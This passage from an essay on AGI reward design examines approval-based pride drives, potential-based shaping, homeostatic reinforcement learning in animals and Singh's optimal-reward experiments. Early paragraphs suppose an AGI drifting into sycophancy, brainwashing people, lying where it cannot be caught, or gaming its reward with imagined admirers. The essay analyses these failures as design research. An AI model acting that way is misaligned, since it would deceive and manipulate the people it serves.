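He prefers the desire-first pathway, in which pride starts from something the agent already enjoys, but he would keep some reward for real people's approval. The AGI is supposed to share its insights with real people, and wanting their approval also brings good things, such as respect for democratic fairness. He admits that this desire also brings sycophancy and a temptation to brainwash people, and he describes the result as a messy balance between motives.

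Byrnes argues both sides of whether pride would survive a great difference in power. On the pessimistic side, he notices that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which it could not get caught, and then nothing would hold it back. People also tend to start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others.

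On the optimistic side, people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he is sure is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about being liked. He tentatively thinks motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

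The cartoon character is a useful test of the esteem formula because nobody can manipulate an imaginary admirer, so the main reason to cancel the reward for approval doesn't apply. A designer might therefore try to cancel the reward only for real people's opinions. But the agent could then choose imaginary admirers who approve of anything, or collect reward by daydreaming. When pessimistic, Byrnes also suspects that pride needs occasional contact with real people who can object. Splitting the drive would weaken the effect of that contact, because their objections would no longer reduce the agent's total reward.

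If a designer already has another source of good motives and needs approval only for teaching, it is reasonable to cancel the approval reward, and it may be safer to leave it out altogether. A designer who relies on approval to make the agent decent has to let it change the best policy, and has to depend on evidence about pride that comes mostly from introspection. A commenter on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* suggested that an approval reward might provide most of the alignment an AGI needs. Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns that it wouldn't work, but no proof that it couldn't.

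## Do the drives of animals cancel out in this way?

Eating is rewarding because it brings the body closer to the state it needs, and the animal loses that progress as it gets hungry again. If the gain and the loss cancelled exactly, hunger would be a natural example of potential-based shaping.

### Hunger as a change in potential

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a mathematical theory of drives like hunger. (Homeostasis is the body's regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar.) Each regulated quantity has a *set point*, its ideal level. The *drive* D is the distance between the body's current state and its set points, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces D:

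r = D(before) − D(after)

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal, but eating past the set point is punishing.

If Φ = −D, this reward is Φ(after) − Φ(before), which is the potential-based formula without the discount factor. As with the reward for learning progress, the missing γ leaves a penalty behind, here (1 − γ)D on every step. Keramati and Gutkin prove the equivalent result for a whole path. If D₀ is the starting drive, the discounted rewards add up to

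D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to the set points. Keramati and Gutkin consider this a central result because it makes seeking reward equivalent to keeping the body stable.

The exact potential-based reward, D(before) − γD(after), would not have this effect. Suppose a mouse has a hunger of 10, one meal reduces it to zero, and γ is 0.9. The table shows the discounted total for four plans.

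| Plan | Drop in hunger as reward | Exact potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat now and stay full | 10 | 10 |
| Eat one step later and stay full | 9 | 10 |
| Stay hungry | 0 | 10 |
| Let hunger rise to 20 and stay there | −10 | 10 |

In the last column, staying hungry brings 10 − 9 = 1 per step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. A mouse with only this drive would have no reason to eat. It would even be indifferent to starving to death, because the potential must be zero at a terminal state and dying would therefore bring the full 10 at once.

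Keramati and Gutkin use the same algebra to explain why animals discount future rewards. Without discounting, an animal's total reward would depend only on where its body started and ended, so it would have no reason to hurry to the set point or stay there. They argue that animals must therefore discount to keep their bodies stable. But this assumes that the reward had to evolve as the drop in D. A penalty for D itself on every step would also keep an animal near its set points, with or without discounting.

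The difference matters when γ is close to 1. With a hunger of 10, putting off a meal by one step lowers the mouse's discounted return by 1 if γ is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if γ is 0.999. An AGI with such a high γ and a similar drive to keep its battery charged might put off charging for a long time. A designer who wants a drive to last should therefore penalise the deviation directly instead of relying on the incentive that remains when γ is left out of the shaping term.

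### Does the theory fit real animals?

Older theories that equated reward with satisfying a need, such as Clark Hull's from the 1940s, had trouble explaining why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily warning cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the cue had come to trigger warming. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal also learned to warm up at the cue, because warming up early reduces the later drop in temperature.

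Their theory also explains why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and texture to estimate how much a mouthful will help, and gives the reward immediately. The body's state changes later, by the amount the water actually helps.

If the estimate is wrong, the rewards no longer cancel, even with the right γ. Suppose the mouse with a hunger of 10 licks a calorie-free sweetener, and its brain estimates that each lick lowers hunger by 2. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the mouse gets a reward of 2 per lick, but its hunger stays at 10 and no later penalty cancels the reward. It can repeat this as often as it likes, just as the bicycle could keep riding in circles. Keramati and Gutkin explain animals' liking for saccharin this way.

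The model adds a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion contains K units of nutrients, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 8 for a portion of 2 units would make the animal maintain a level 2 units too high. Even a modest bonus can cause permanent overeating if nothing cancels it.

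Another of their simulations suggests that a cancelling drive could still protect a young learner. They started 100,000 agents at 30 units from the set point and let each move one unit up or down per step. The agents didn't know which levels were dangerous, but none went further than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps. Each step outwards brought an immediate punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat that step. Agents that didn't discount, for which the drop in drive is exactly potential-based, also avoided extremes. But these agents could always step back, so the simulation is weaker evidence about dangers like lava, where one step is fatal.

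Later work has extended the theory. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) adds an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses to the taste of salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over long periods. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives artificial agents the same kind of reward, still without γ. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps this definition of reward.

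Dopamine recordings are unlikely to show whether the brain's formula includes γ. Over a fraction of a second, any plausible discount factor is so close to 1 that both versions predict almost the same signal. Choices are more informative. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal that must experience both a relief and an equal setback will choose the relief first. With γ = 0.9, if the mouse's hunger falls from 10 to 4 and then returns to 10, its total reward is 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6. If hunger first rises to 16 and then returns to 10, the total is −0.6. Under the exact potential-based formula, both orders are worth 1.9, so the mouse would have no preference.

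Everyday behaviour also suggests that hunger doesn't cancel. Adult animals still work for food after thousands of meals. If hunger cancelled, they should have learned by then that satisfying it brings no net reward. Taste might supply a separate reward that keeps them eating, but then that reward doesn't cancel.

### Dopamine and new sounds

Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards for things the body regulates, and they call novelty and social rewards a key challenge for the future. Kakade and Dayan's dopamine model does cover novelty, and they propose more directly that brains use potential-based shaping.

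In 1997, Horvitz, Stewart and Jacobs played unfamiliar tones to cats and found dopamine cells that fired in a burst and then fell below their normal rate. For very noticeable sounds, this response kept occurring over many trials. The burst and dip look like a reward that the brain gives and promptly takes back, as potential-based shaping would require. Some recordings from monkeys show a small burst to a new stimulus with no dip, which fits a plain novelty bonus better, although the monkeys may have been starting to learn that the stimulus predicted juice.

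The timing of the first dip could distinguish the two explanations. With shaping, the dip appears on the first trial, because the potential falls whether or not the animal has learned anything. A plain bonus that lasts for two moments can also produce a dip, but only after several trials, once the animal has started to expect the second part. The cat recordings don't clearly show what happened in the earliest trials, so they can't tell us which explanation is right.

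A burst and a dip can also occur without any bonus. Schultz and Romo recorded from monkeys in front of two boxes, only one of which ever contained food. When the empty box opened, dopamine cells fired briefly and then went quiet for about a tenth of a second. Kakade and Dayan propose that for an instant the monkey couldn't tell which box had opened. If the food is worth 2 and both boxes are equally likely, the monkey's estimate jumps to 1 and then drops to 0. A cat might similarly mistake a new tone for a familiar one that means food.

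Behaviour suggests that at least part of the reward for novelty doesn't cancel. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also stays attractive without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward normally fades. If the reward for novelty cancelled, interest in exploring for its own sake should fade too.

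Dopamine may also encourage exploration without working as a reward. Kakade and Dayan suggest that the burst could trigger hardwired habits, such as turning towards a new object and approaching it, and that these habits might continue despite the dip. A designer could copy this by giving a young machine an exploratory reflex, and could later disable it without having to cancel a reward.

Reinforcement learning researchers also use a bonus that grows the longer an agent stays away from a place, so that the agent never stops exploring. Kakade and Dayan found no sign of such a bonus in the dopamine recordings, perhaps because the monkeys' tasks gave them little reason to keep exploring. Some simulated animals do much better with the bonus.

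### When the designer's own goal makes a poor reward

Singh and his colleagues study which reward function works best for an agent with limited abilities, a problem they introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguish between the agent's reward, which it learns from, and its score, which measures what its designer wants or what evolution selects for. The *optimal reward function* is the one that leads the agent to the highest lifetime score, averaged over the environments it might face. The score itself is one of the candidate reward functions.

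In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives in a grid of nine cells, which form three dead-end corridors joined at one side. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. It learns a model of its world and finds the best plan according to that model, but the model is based on the false assumption that what the bird sees now contains everything it needs to know.

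The score is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues gave the bird a weighted mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for variety. The reward for variety is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The table shows averages over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten |
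|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Rewarding the bird only for what its designer wanted was far worse than giving it no reward. The model kept predicting worms in places where the bird had eaten before, so the bird got stuck. The reward for variety kept the bird moving from one corridor to the next.

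Potential-based shaping could not have helped this bird if the potential was a fixed function of what it sees. The 1999 theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in the bird's model. Since the bird always follows the best plan according to that model, shaping would leave its choices unchanged. Only a reward that changes the best policy can make up for such a mistake.

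*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the same bird with one that could keep track of the corridors it had checked. The bird with the best mixture ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, while the one with a better memory, rewarded only for eating, ate about 115. If a designer can remove the limitation, doing so works better than compensating for it with a drive.

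They also tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. A bird with no foresight acted randomly whatever its reward, and one that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. For birds between these extremes, the best mixture of rewards helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

Potential-based shaping can also fix short foresight. Sorg and colleagues point out that if a planner's only flaw is short foresight, using the true long-term values as the potential corrects it completely, but the designer has to know those values.

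Many planners also save time by sampling only some of the possible futures, which can cause errors anywhere in a plan. A potential adds the same amount to any two routes of equal length that start and end in the same states, so it can't correct a planner that misjudges one of them. An unrestricted reward can penalise just that route, and in experiments such rewards could outperform even the best potential.

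Sometimes the best reward discourages exploring. In another world, a bird couldn't tell two dark cells apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the dark on the same side, apparently expecting to come out on the other. The best reward included a penalty for being where the bird's model made errors, the opposite of a curiosity bonus for prediction error. The bird then took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. The same reward, with its weights rounded off, raised the number from 34 to 80 in a world where a fan blew the bird off course.

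Singh and colleagues also simulated something like a kitten's play. An animal lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one made a hungry animal prefer opening a box to most other actions, even while the boxes were empty, so it was ready when the food arrived. They argue that a shaping reward would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived, because the animal would gradually learn to offset it.

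### The case for keeping the best policy unchanged

These experiments show that a reward outside the potential-based form can be much better for a limited agent. To find such rewards, the researchers simulated complete lives with many different rewards and counted the food eaten. Nobody could do this for an AGI in the real world, and its designers' goals are much harder to measure than food. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of shaping, such as the bicycle riding in circles, to rewards that are not potential-based, whereas a badly chosen potential mainly affects how the agent learns.

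A reward that compensates for a weakness can also become harmful once the agent outgrows that weakness. Suppose the bird gains a perfect memory but keeps the best mixture from the table. With five actions in each of nine cells, it could cycle through all 45 combinations, including bumping into every wall. By a rough calculation, it would earn about 0.97 per step for variety. If it searched for worms as efficiently as possible, it would repeat its movements more often and earn only about 0.93 for variety, plus 0.02 for worms. The bird would therefore earn more reward by cycling through every combination, although it would eat fewer than half as many worms.

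An AGI that learns throughout its life might outgrow many of its early limitations, and by then deleting an auxiliary drive might not undo what the drive had taught it. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, but it cannot correct some of the limitations that make auxiliary drives useful.

### Why evolution had no need for cancelling rewards

Hunger, thirst and the urge to keep warm have to last, because an animal needs food, water and warmth at every age. Play and curiosity look more like scaffolding, since much of their benefit comes from what the animal learns, though these drives can also last.

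Evolution favours whatever leads to the most offspring over a whole life, including the time spent learning. An adult cat that still enjoys chasing string loses a little time and energy, but if this hardly affects how many kittens it has, there is almost no selection against that enjoyment. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by wanting only descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, so it helps them to value eating and sex as well.

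A designer, by contrast, cares about what the machine wants after training, because it may gain new abilities and face situations she never tested. Reproductive success is also a poor substitute for her aims. Keramati and Gutkin note that evolution can even favour parents who sacrifice themselves for their young. She could run a similar search using her own score instead of offspring, but it would still favour any lasting desire that raised the score in its simulated worlds. If she wanted the drives to leave no such desires, she would have to add that as a separate requirement, which evolution never had.
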